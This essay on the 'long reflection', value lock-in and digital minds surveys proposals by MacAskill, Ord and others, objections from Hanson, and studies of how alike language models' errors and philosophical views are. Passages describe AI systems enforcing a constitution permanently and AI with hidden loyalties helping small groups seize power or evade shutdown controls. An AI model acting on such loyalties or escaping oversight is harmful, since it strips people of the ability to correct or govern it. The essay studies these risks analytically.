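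In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview, Ord said the reflection could last "as long as it needs to be". His test in *The Precipice*, sufficient confidence in the broad shape of the goal, avoids Hanson's veto because it doesn't require everyone to agree. But it leaves open whose confidence counts, and people who are badly wrong can be very confident. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery.

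### Protecting the people who reflect

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord whether the reflection would in practice look like politics, with all its tribalism. Ord agreed that public debate today is very poor. He wanted conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than whatever terms rival groups had reached when they stopped fighting. He took some hope from the fact that philosophers and other writers already discuss the ideal future, and hardly anyone fights over it because nobody can yet put the answers into practice. Ord thinks the fight may become fierce once people realise they can act on the answers. If he is right, some of the best conditions for reflecting exist before the period he and MacAskill set aside for it.

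People can also corrupt each other's values without fighting. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of ideas so catchy that people who consider them are likely to adopt them, and then become less willing to change their minds again. MacAskill has suggested discouraging lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. An AI adviser could get around such a rule without lying, through its choice of comparisons, and small pushes in one direction would add up over thousands of years.

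Separate groups with different advisers could provide a check. If they started with similar values and ended far apart, people might suspect that someone had led one astray. But the check works only if honest reflection would have brought them to similar conclusions, and there are serious reasons to doubt that.

### Whether views would improve

A reflection that stopped economic growth might make people worse at thinking. In war, trade and engineering, people suffer for misjudging the world, and a firm that promotes people for their fashionable opinions will lose money to one that promotes them for their work. Without such pressure, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or make the believer look good. Without growth, people can also get richer mainly at each other's expense, so they have a strong reason to use moral arguments against each other.

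Stocker adds that philosophers may need the pressure of events. The historian Thucydides wanted to write "a possession for all time", but could not have written it without living through a particular war. The philosophers of the long reflection would also be shaped by their circumstances. If their peaceful society had come about by creating and destroying trillions of AI minds, they might find reasons why those minds did not matter, much as Aristotle justified slavery.

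A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people who reason for too long without checking their conclusions against the world will probably go astray, because any step may be wrong. If each step is 95% reliable, for example, a chain of 20 steps is sound only about 36% of the time. The commenter concludes that people should reflect while they expand into space, not before.

These objections are strong against a total halt but much weaker against Ord's version, in which people could keep trading, doing science and trying new ways of living as long as they could still undo the results. MacAskill has proposed encouraging cultural variety and fairly free migration, so that people can show which societies they prefer by moving to them. He would also consider limiting each country's population to keep any one country from dominating the others. That limit conflicts with free migration,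 because the most attractive country would reach it and have to turn people away.

Material progress is also a poor guide where the victims have no power. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Competition made the farms more efficient but did not improve how they treated the animals. The same could happen to digital minds, which cannot leave a society that mistreats them unless someone lets them.

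### Would reflective people agree?

In 2018, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He said that if they didn't, he would become more doubtful that there is a fact of the matter. By 2025, he and Moorhouse were arguing that such agreement is unlikely. They consider whether there would be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about.

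MacAskill and Moorhouse think the wide agreement among people today is weak evidence that they share the same ultimate goals. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, the differences between their goals matter more. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss. This would look terrible to someone who values getting what one wants, since a person in that state might hardly want anything.

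Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. Similarly, people whose moral views are close now may disagree after much more reflection.

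The record of moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. People naturally think history has moved towards better values, because they judge it by the values they inherited from it. Where progress was real, it often came from people who protested on their own behalf. Chickens can't protest, and developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people would refuse to act on it or would avoid learning it. If there are not, each person reflects from a different starting point and by a different method. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. There are a vast number of possible answers,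 and nothing would lead them to the same ones.

Wise AI advisers might not lead people to question their views. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. Greater wealth might not make people much more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

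How discouraging this is depends on how closely people have to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even if two people's ideals differ only slightly, one person's ideal future can have almost no value by the other's standard. People need to agree on much less to avoid a terrible mistake. The officials in the digital-minds case can conclude that making billions of programs suffer is wrong without knowing what the best possible experience is. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about beauty, which people can plan for more or less carefully even if it isn't objective. Reflection therefore seems more likely to remove some gross errors than to produce a shared plan for the universe.

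### Trade between moral views

Stocker called the long reflection "pointless" partly because there may be no single answer to find. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that real values can be incompatible, and Stocker gives the example that no state has lived up to the ideals of ancient Greece and Rome without systematically breaking Christian moral rules. Ord replied to this kind of worry that people could still look for the best achievable compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how such a compromise might work.

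Suppose most people want a pleasant future much like the best of ordinary life, and a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value different things can also share the same resources, for example by creating a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

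Trade could protect digital minds even in a world that mostly ignored them. If treating them well were cheap, a minority with resources who cared about them could pay the majority to do it, even if the digital minds had no votes or legal representation.

This works badly between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Worshippers of two rival gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are a greater danger. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over their wealth. If bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

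Trade also needs many people to have power when the bargaining starts. If a handful of people control everything, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view. Waiting to bargain until a reflection has made everyone rich could also make compromise harder. People of ordinary means might settle for a comfortable life, but once they are immensely rich, they may want only things they can never have enough of.

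MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Someone who expects neither agreement nor good bargains might decide to seize power instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold might add only a millionth of the value the future would have if that person controlled everything. That person could achieve more by improving the odds in a world where people would largely converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who can multiply their power enormously. That exception could cover the leaders of a powerful state or AI company, who are also the people best able to break a long reflection.

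### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill makes a more recent proposal that does not depend on one long pause. He uses the word viatopia, meaning "by way of this place", for a society that is not yet ideal but is heading towards something close to the best possible future, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. He compares such a society to a teenager who does not know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. The long reflection is now one possible form of viatopia.

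MacAskill contrasts the idea with two alternatives. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but people in every generation have been confident about ideals that their descendants found appalling. Other reformers, following what the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. A government could not use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

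Viatopia would have things that are useful to a society whatever its members want, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People can agree that they need these things even if they will later disagree about their ultimate goals, so the proposal suits the limited agreement described in *Convergence and Compromise*. MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional, also includes a wide range of options, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

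MacAskill has suggested building up to a long reflection from shorter delays, and has compared the process to a constitutional convention that keeps extending its work. Delegates might agree to meet for one year before anyone claims land in space, for instance. During that year they might realize they had not considered whether digital minds should own any of it, and vote for two more years. Nobody would have to persuade the world at the start to accept 10,000 years of philosophy, and the delegates would continue only while they were finding questions that mattered.

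Viatopia largely avoids the worry about stagnation, since growth and new technology are among its aims. It also partly answers Hanson, because most of society could keep changing. But keeping options open still means stopping people who would close them, which may take the same international power that Hanson feared. The wish for stable arrangements is also a modest form of lock-in. To design debates in which better arguments win, people need some idea of what makes a philosophical argument better, which brings back the unsolved problem of metaphilosophy.

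Stocker's charge that the long reflection is impossible is harder to test against viatopia, because MacAskill has so far said more about what such a society would have than about how to create it. A convention, at least, would need a rule for when the delegates cannot agree on an extension. If everyone is then free to act, the states and companies readiest to act have a reason to make the talks fail. If the ban continues until the delegates agree to lift it, a few of them can keep it in place forever, as Hanson feared.

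## How values could be locked in, and rules that postpone it

A society can reconsider its values only while someone with power might still change them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of how it could lose that ability. The paper defines global value lock-in as the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

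Under this definition, lock-in is a fall in uncertainty about the future, and society can keep changing afterwards. Suppose two powers with opposed values are racing to build superintelligent AI. The winner may rewrite its laws and customs many times over the next million years. But if its values shape all those changes, anyone who knew who won could rule out futures that had seemed likely the day before. *What is lock-in* quotes a rival definition, which requires some property of the world to hold, very probably, for a very long time. That definition would exclude a race whose winner kept changing.

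Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. This definition has a different problem, which is that whether a change is possible depends on who would be making it. A ruler might be able to free every digital mind tomorrow, even though its designers made sure it would never want to, so the change would still be possible for that ruler.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their own account of lock-in also has a drawback. It doesn't distinguish between a rash decision to lock in someone's current best guess and a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments. Only the rash decision should worry people who want to keep philosophical questions open, because reflection is meant to narrow down the answers eventually.

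### An AI that guards a constitution

Past regimes rarely kept their values for long, because rulers died, soldiers changed sides, and written rules failed to cover new cases. AGI could remove all these obstacles, and MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) sets out how in four steps. For example, the government in the digital-minds case might come to dominate the world and want its constitution, which classes programs as property, to last forever.

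Locking in a constitution begins with training an AI to understand it in detail and to have the goal of enforcing it. This is easier than the alignment problem AI companies face, because the AI needs only human-level ability and a government without rivals can use slow, expensive methods to check it.

The government then gives the AI the means of enforcement. The AI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, consult the AI in disputes, and stop anyone from building robots loyal to something else. Strikes and mutinies no longer threaten the state, because machines can do all the work it depends on. Surveillance would also be affordable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated in 2022 that it cost $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses, and they expected the price to fall.

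Next, the government stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no fire or earthquake can destroy them all. Comparing the copies also corrects small faults. If each copy of a stored digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

An AI's values can shift as it learns about the world, even if the original is stored perfectly, so the last step is to reload the original and have it check its successors. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The government can load several copies of the original, describe the case to each in a different order, and see whether they agree.

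This step could make a philosophical mistake permanent. Suppose that after two centuries the working systems study new evidence and conclude that programs suffer. The originals, which have not followed the research, may see only that their successors want to break a rule the originals were built to protect, and would then order a reset. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that drift can be hard to distinguish from learning, and that a sufficiently fearful institution could ban the research altogether. Even an incoherent set of values could survive "simply by preventing philosophical progress".

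Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone will build one. They are especially confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. They also acknowledge that all serious moral inquiry might converge on the same values, in which case only institutions that refused to inquire could preserve other values.

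The method could work without a world government. A single country could use it at home, and two rivals could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

### Immortal rulers and designed heirs

Values could also last because the people who hold them live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Researchers disagree about how much death has limited tyrants so far. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that without ageing the average dictator would rule only about four years longer. Immortality would probably be most dangerous if loyal machines also protected the ruler from coups.

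Mortal rulers could instead design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose goals are chosen by their makers. A dictator could therefore create subjects who all sincerely approve of the regime, and would have no need to spy on them. Designed successors could also entrench values in a free society. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older generations die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies that give new minds the morality of the day would end it.

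People might also make their own beliefs permanent. Once they can edit their minds precisely, a religious zealot could become unable to doubt, and a political extremist could adopt an irreversible preference for one party to prove their loyalty. MacAskill expects ordinary people to feel the pressure too. If some citizens of the digital-minds state made themselves incapable of believing that programs suffer, those who kept an open mind might start to look like traitors.

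### How much this century could settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today. Resolving a third of the variance would typically leave people in 2100 with odds of about 79 to 21 in favor of one outcome or the other.

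The figure is a judgment, not a model's output, and rests partly on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. MacAskill thinks AGI would probably set off explosive technological progress, in which even a small lead could grow until one country or alliance dominated the rest. Leaders would want to secure their power against new weapons and ideologies, and longer lives would give them selfish reasons to keep it. Earlier efforts to suppress rival beliefs suggest that they would try. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350.

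A regime would not need the technology for permanent rule at the start. It could use ten secure years to arrange the next twenty, and those to arrange the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For example, suppose a regime has a 95% chance of surviving each decade. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is less than 1%. If it instead has a 95% chance of surviving each term, and the terms start at ten years and double in length each time, its chance of lasting more than a million years is about 42%.

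### Hanson's objections

Even Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this century may be the most important in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson (2022) argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and software, which never has to die, "consistently rots". He also argued that immortality does not bring power, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals.

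The guardian AI partly addresses the point about values, because no nation has ever had an untouched copy of its founders to consult. But software rots mostly because the world around it changes, and a guardian could prevent that only by controlling most of the world. Hanson's doubts about takeover therefore matter more. The only scenario he thought could remotely produce a takeover was "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he had long been sceptical of it.

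MacAskill's 2025 essay describes a form of lock-in that depends less on foom, a very rapid takeoff in AI capability. If defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, several powers could each keep what they hold forever, without any one ruling the world. New technology has always overturned such advantages, as it did with castles, so this lock-in would last only if defence kept its advantage until there was little left to invent.

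Hanson also pointed out that "forever" is too strong, because aliens would arrive in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that aliens could end a lock-in, but mistreating digital minds for a billion years would still be bad.

Hanson's last objection is to regulating competition as a way to prevent lock-in. Unregulated competition might eventually make values converge, but he guesses that they would converge much faster under a central power strong enough to regulate it. Anyone who proposes rules against lock-in has to show that enforcing them would not create such a power.

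### Laws that expire

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that no society could make a perpetual law, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson* reproduces the passage in which he compared two generations to two independent nations, neither of which may bind the other. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) explains that both men took this to be the length of a generation.

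MacAskill revives the idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He wants major new laws and institutions to end after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. The period could also depend on how much computation has been done, since AI might fit centuries of thinking into a few years. He especially recommends such time limits where people do not yet know enough to decide well, as with rights for AI systems.

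If a law that classes programs as property has no expiry date, anyone who comes to doubt it must assemble a majority to repeal it. An expiry date shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who must assemble a majority to renew it.

Madison warned that if laws expired and legislators failed to renew them in time, every right that depended on them would disappear, including most property rights. He also thought that later generations owed something for the improvements they inherited, and that some debts would take more than 19 years to repay. His warning about lapsed laws applies equally to laws that protect the weak. If parliament gave AI programs temporary protection from abuse and then failed to agree on a renewal, billions of them could lose it at once.

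An expiry date can also fail because a law's effects outlast it. If a law treats programs as property for 20 years, pension funds might come to own the companies that run them, and voters would have to give up some of their retirement savings to change the law. A first term of 20 years may therefore be too long.

### The Intelsat precedent

A powerful country will sometimes accept temporary terms and later give up control, as the United States did with Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in August 1964. These gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would stay at or above 50.5%. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms.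 Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had been running the system.

The arrangement worked because all the parties expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The allies could wait for a stronger bargaining position, and the United States was willing to give up later influence in exchange for speed and early influence. Its negotiators still tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

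Some early decisions also lasted beyond the interim terms. The United States wanted satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth, partly because they could serve developing countries, and it had the most votes when Intelsat chose its design. By the time the permanent terms took effect, the network had covered every inhabited continent for over three years, and replacing the satellites would have been much harder for the members than redistributing votes.

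MacAskill has drafted a similar treaty for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The members would replace these terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

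The comparison with Intelsat is weakest here because, if AGI widens the leader's advantage, the allies will have less bargaining power when the talks begin than they had when they signed. The draft tries to preserve some of that power by giving every founding government access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and by splitting the encrypted AI model among them. These measures will stop working if the leader can build a new system elsewhere before anyone notices.

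### Limits on claiming space

Settling space could lock in a distribution of power even without a guardian AI. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without a war. Stars beyond the solar system could be claimed quickly, and if they are easy to defend, whoever first claims one might hold it indefinitely. MacAskill wants to delay large-scale extraction and settlement in space so that the first country able to launch does not decide who owns most of the universe.

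Governments could ban certain claims in space or require international approval for them. They could also agree to limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that forbids travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, while officials regard such travel as extremely unlikely for decades. For the same reason, they don't seriously discuss the broader rules. The Outer Space Treaty is unclear about which private uses of space it forbids, and American policy is very permissive towards private extraction.

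A single breach could defeat a limit of this kind. Small probes travelling close to the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch, and MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours could send them to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the limits would do more harm than good. They prefer clear property rights in medium-sized parcels, even if the first to arrive get them, because common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use. Trade can then move the parcels to whoever values them most. They point out that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today.

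That history is less reassuring than it looks. The American government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil, but the owners of a well-defended star might be able to defy any court. Trade also favours buyers who have something to offer, and digital minds that the law treats as property could not buy anything.

### Safeguards against seizures of power

A small group that used AI to seize a government could close every open question at once. MacAskill, drawing on work by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help such a group. The AI could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, it could hide such a loyalty, or a few people could have exclusive access to its abilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design.

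Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and limit how even their own senior executives can use them. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch oversee it. MacAskill would also give citizens superintelligent advisers to help them defend democracy. These measures would keep power distributed, so that if people in one place changed their minds, their new view could still spread.

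These safeguards have gaps. Testers may miss a hidden loyalty, and using several suppliers offers little protection if one person controls them all. An AI that obeys the law would not stop a leader who changes the law first. Developers could fix that by building an AI that defends the constitution even against a lawful government, but it would be mostly the same as the guardian AI described above. The difference would be whether people could still amend what it enforces.

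### Who decides on renewal

All these rules assume that someone will be able to reconsider them properly. Suppose the law on digital minds comes up for renewal after 20 years, and officials again ask an AI system whether programs suffer. If its developers trained it on two decades of writing from a society that treated programs as property, it may well repeat the first answer. Voters who consult similar chatbots may agree, without anyone having planned it. Parliament would then renew the law on schedule without anyone having reconsidered it.

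The renewal becomes even harder if AI systems can vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that copying an AI is cheap and that its maker can shape its preferences. If each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. They suggest denying the vote to systems that merely do what their owners want, capping the share of votes that AI systems hold, limiting how fast they can reproduce, or requiring some random variation in the political views of new ones.

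They say the best rule depends partly on whether AI systems have a wellbeing that matters morally. The digital-minds government would therefore have to assume an answer to its question in order to decide who may vote on it. It could reduce the damage by letting people speak for the programs in the debate before deciding whether the programs should vote.

### Whether a ban on lock-in is a lock-in

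Goldstein and Salib would prevent ordinary majorities from changing many of these voting rules, which means fixing some things to keep others open. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes. An effective ban on lock-in is itself a lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because it makes many possible futures very unlikely.

A rule that postpones lock-in can still leave far more open than it closes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But such an institution might need much of the same machinery as a tyranny, and whoever controlled that machinery could remove the exceptions. MacAskill also warns that a commitment to a few minimal moral norms could grow into a much more thorough lock-in.

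Jefferson would presumably have wanted the ban to expire as well. If legislators had to renew it every 20 years and were 98% likely to do so each time, it would have only about a 36% chance of lasting 1,000 years without a gap. One gap might be enough for someone to make their values permanent, whereas if legislators keep the ban too long, their successors can still lift it.

Expiry dates therefore suit rules that can lapse without doing irreparable damage. A ban on anyone ruling permanently fits better among the few constitution-like constraints that Ord proposed. Keeping the ban narrow reduces the enforcement it needs, which partly answers Hanson's objection.

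### Whether liberal institutions are enough

Much of this resembles ordinary liberal politics, which some critics think would work better. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this case in reply to Dai, who wants people to avoid committing to a detailed set of values before they have reasoned carefully about it. Ngo argued that, threats to human survival aside, Dai's strategy leads to roughly what classical liberals already want. They oppose expansionist powers, uphold democracy, protect free speech and favour growth, which prevents several kinds of lock-in and gives later generations more options.

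Ngo trusts such rules of thumb because people can reach them from many starting points, and he regards careful philosophy as one of the riskier ways to reach them. Historically, intellectuals have been the most likely to commit to a detailed ideology, such as communism, while most people took it less seriously, so the world might need less philosophy.

Dai accepted some overlap but thought "convergence" was a stretch, since classical liberals do not prioritize basing moral change on careful reasoning rather than competition for status. Dai also asked how anyone would know when to adjust the rules of thumb without a principle behind them. Ngo doubted that "careful thinking" meant anything definite, because most academic philosophy would not qualify, and asked for historical examples. Dai blamed careless philosophy for social Darwinism and for the attempt to turn China from a monarchy into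 a republic overnight, and credited careful philosophy with making AI researchers wary of building one true morality into their systems. These examples are better evidence that bad philosophy does harm than that careful philosophers could have prevented it.

Goldstein and Salib's mechanism for the liberal case is that voters can notice when things are going badly and remove the government, even if they don't know which policy is best. They add that lock-in of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe needs an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights all work against creating one. They see no obvious reason why the members of a free society would agree to it.

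This argument is strong for mistakes that hurt voters and for lock-in by agreement. It is weaker if one country or company gains dominance through a sudden lead in AI, because nobody else would have to agree. It is also weak for mistakes that hurt those who cannot vote, such as digital minds.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that lock-in would matter much to their case. Markets give people what they want even when those people are selfish, so a society with fixed, mediocre values could still do very well. They concede that this depends on measuring welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and that lock-in might be more worrying if welfare consists of things like pleasure or friendship. Measuring welfare only by satisfied preferences also implies that a billion programs designed to want nothing except servitude are doing well.

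## Keeping AI systems' philosophical views varied

When the digital-minds law comes up for renewal, the officials could put their question to ten AI systems instead of one. This would help only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. Suppose the officials are undecided, and each system gets such questions right 80% of the time. If three systems with unrelated errors all answer that programs cannot suffer, the odds that they are right are 64 to 1, but if the three are copies of one another, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as after hearing just one.

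A standard formula covers the cases in between. Suppose N advisers each estimate a number, such as the probability that a program can suffer. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from a smaller group of independent advisers, whose number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten systems count as about 5.3 independent advisers at ρ = 0.1, but only about 1.6 at ρ = 0.6. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.6 even a million systems count as fewer than 1.7. When errors are that similar, the officials gain far more by finding systems whose errors are less similar than by consulting more of the same kind, which adds almost nothing.

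### Agreeing too soon

Advisers can also agree too early. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, models how this happens among scientists choosing between two theories. Each scientist tests the theory that currently looks better and sees some colleagues' results. A run of bad luck can make the better theory look worse, and if everyone hears about it at once, they all stop testing that theory, so no new results arrive to correct the mistake. In Zollman's example, a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and researchers mostly dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

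Suppose a new treatment cures 55% of patients and the old one cures 50%. In a trial with 20 patients, the new treatment will cure fewer than half of them about 25% of the time. If every doctor relies on one such trial, the profession has a one-in-four chance of giving up the better treatment. If four groups each run their own trial before comparing notes, the chance that all four give it up is about 0.4%.

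In Zollman's model, groups found the truth more reliably when members heard from fewer colleagues or started with stronger convictions. But groups with both features could stay divided for far too long, so the disagreement has to end eventually. In philosophy, an early objection might look decisive even though it can be answered. If every AI system learns from the same literature that the objection succeeds, perhaps none of them will look for the answer.

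### How alike the models are

Philosophy has no answer key, so nobody can measure how often two AI systems share a philosophical error, but researchers can measure shared errors on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

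These percentages show that the models are far from independent, although they are not values of ρ. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Pairs of models shared more errors if they had the same developer or underlying architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but become worse at catching each other's mistakes.

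Models also give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to score pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. For pairs of different models, the average score ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

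Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8, which the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. In the new sample of 750 metaphors, 80% compared time to a river.

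Neither team collected human answers to the same requests. But Kim and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, measured the range of claims that models make about the world. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how many equally common claims would give the same variety. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, so a simple web search was at least 18.7% more varied than any of the models.

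Variety had increased over time in every family of models except Qwen. Models that could consult web pages gave much more varied answers than the same models without them, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. These results are encouraging about the breadth of each model's answers, but they provide little evidence about the differences between models. Two systems could each present a wide range of claims and still leave out the same ones. The study also counted claims without checking whether they were true, and some of the variety on the web comes from mistakes.

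### Models on philosophers' questions

The philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the PhilPapers Survey, a 2020 questionnaire on the main disputes in philosophy. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that models often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks.

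*LLMs views on philosophy 2026* describes a similar test in which each model answered the survey five times. In 90% of their answers, the models accepted that there is a hard problem of consciousness, meaning that a full account of how the brain works would still not explain why anyone has experiences. Among philosophers, 62% accepted this. Every model would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and none would push someone off a footbridge to stop it.

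The models all agree on some puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take a smaller, visible prize as well. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it expected the player to leave the visible prize. Philosophers have argued for decades about which choice is right. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that all the major models would take only the box, and that they also agreed on two other disputed puzzles about choice and probability.

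Models also disagree a good deal. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions about human nature, knowledge, morality and the cosmos. The models agreed on about half. They differed on whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge, and only the two Chinese models endorsed collectivism. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on controversial public issues and found them nearly unanimous on 26 issues, about a quarter of the total.

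Models also behave differently when they have to act. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a set of 100 ethical dilemmas in which Claude refused tasks that required it to lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. In a small test reported in *Do language models have consistent moral views*, Llama judged two equally reckless drivers alike although only one had killed a pedestrian. Mistral and Qwen treated the death as morally relevant.

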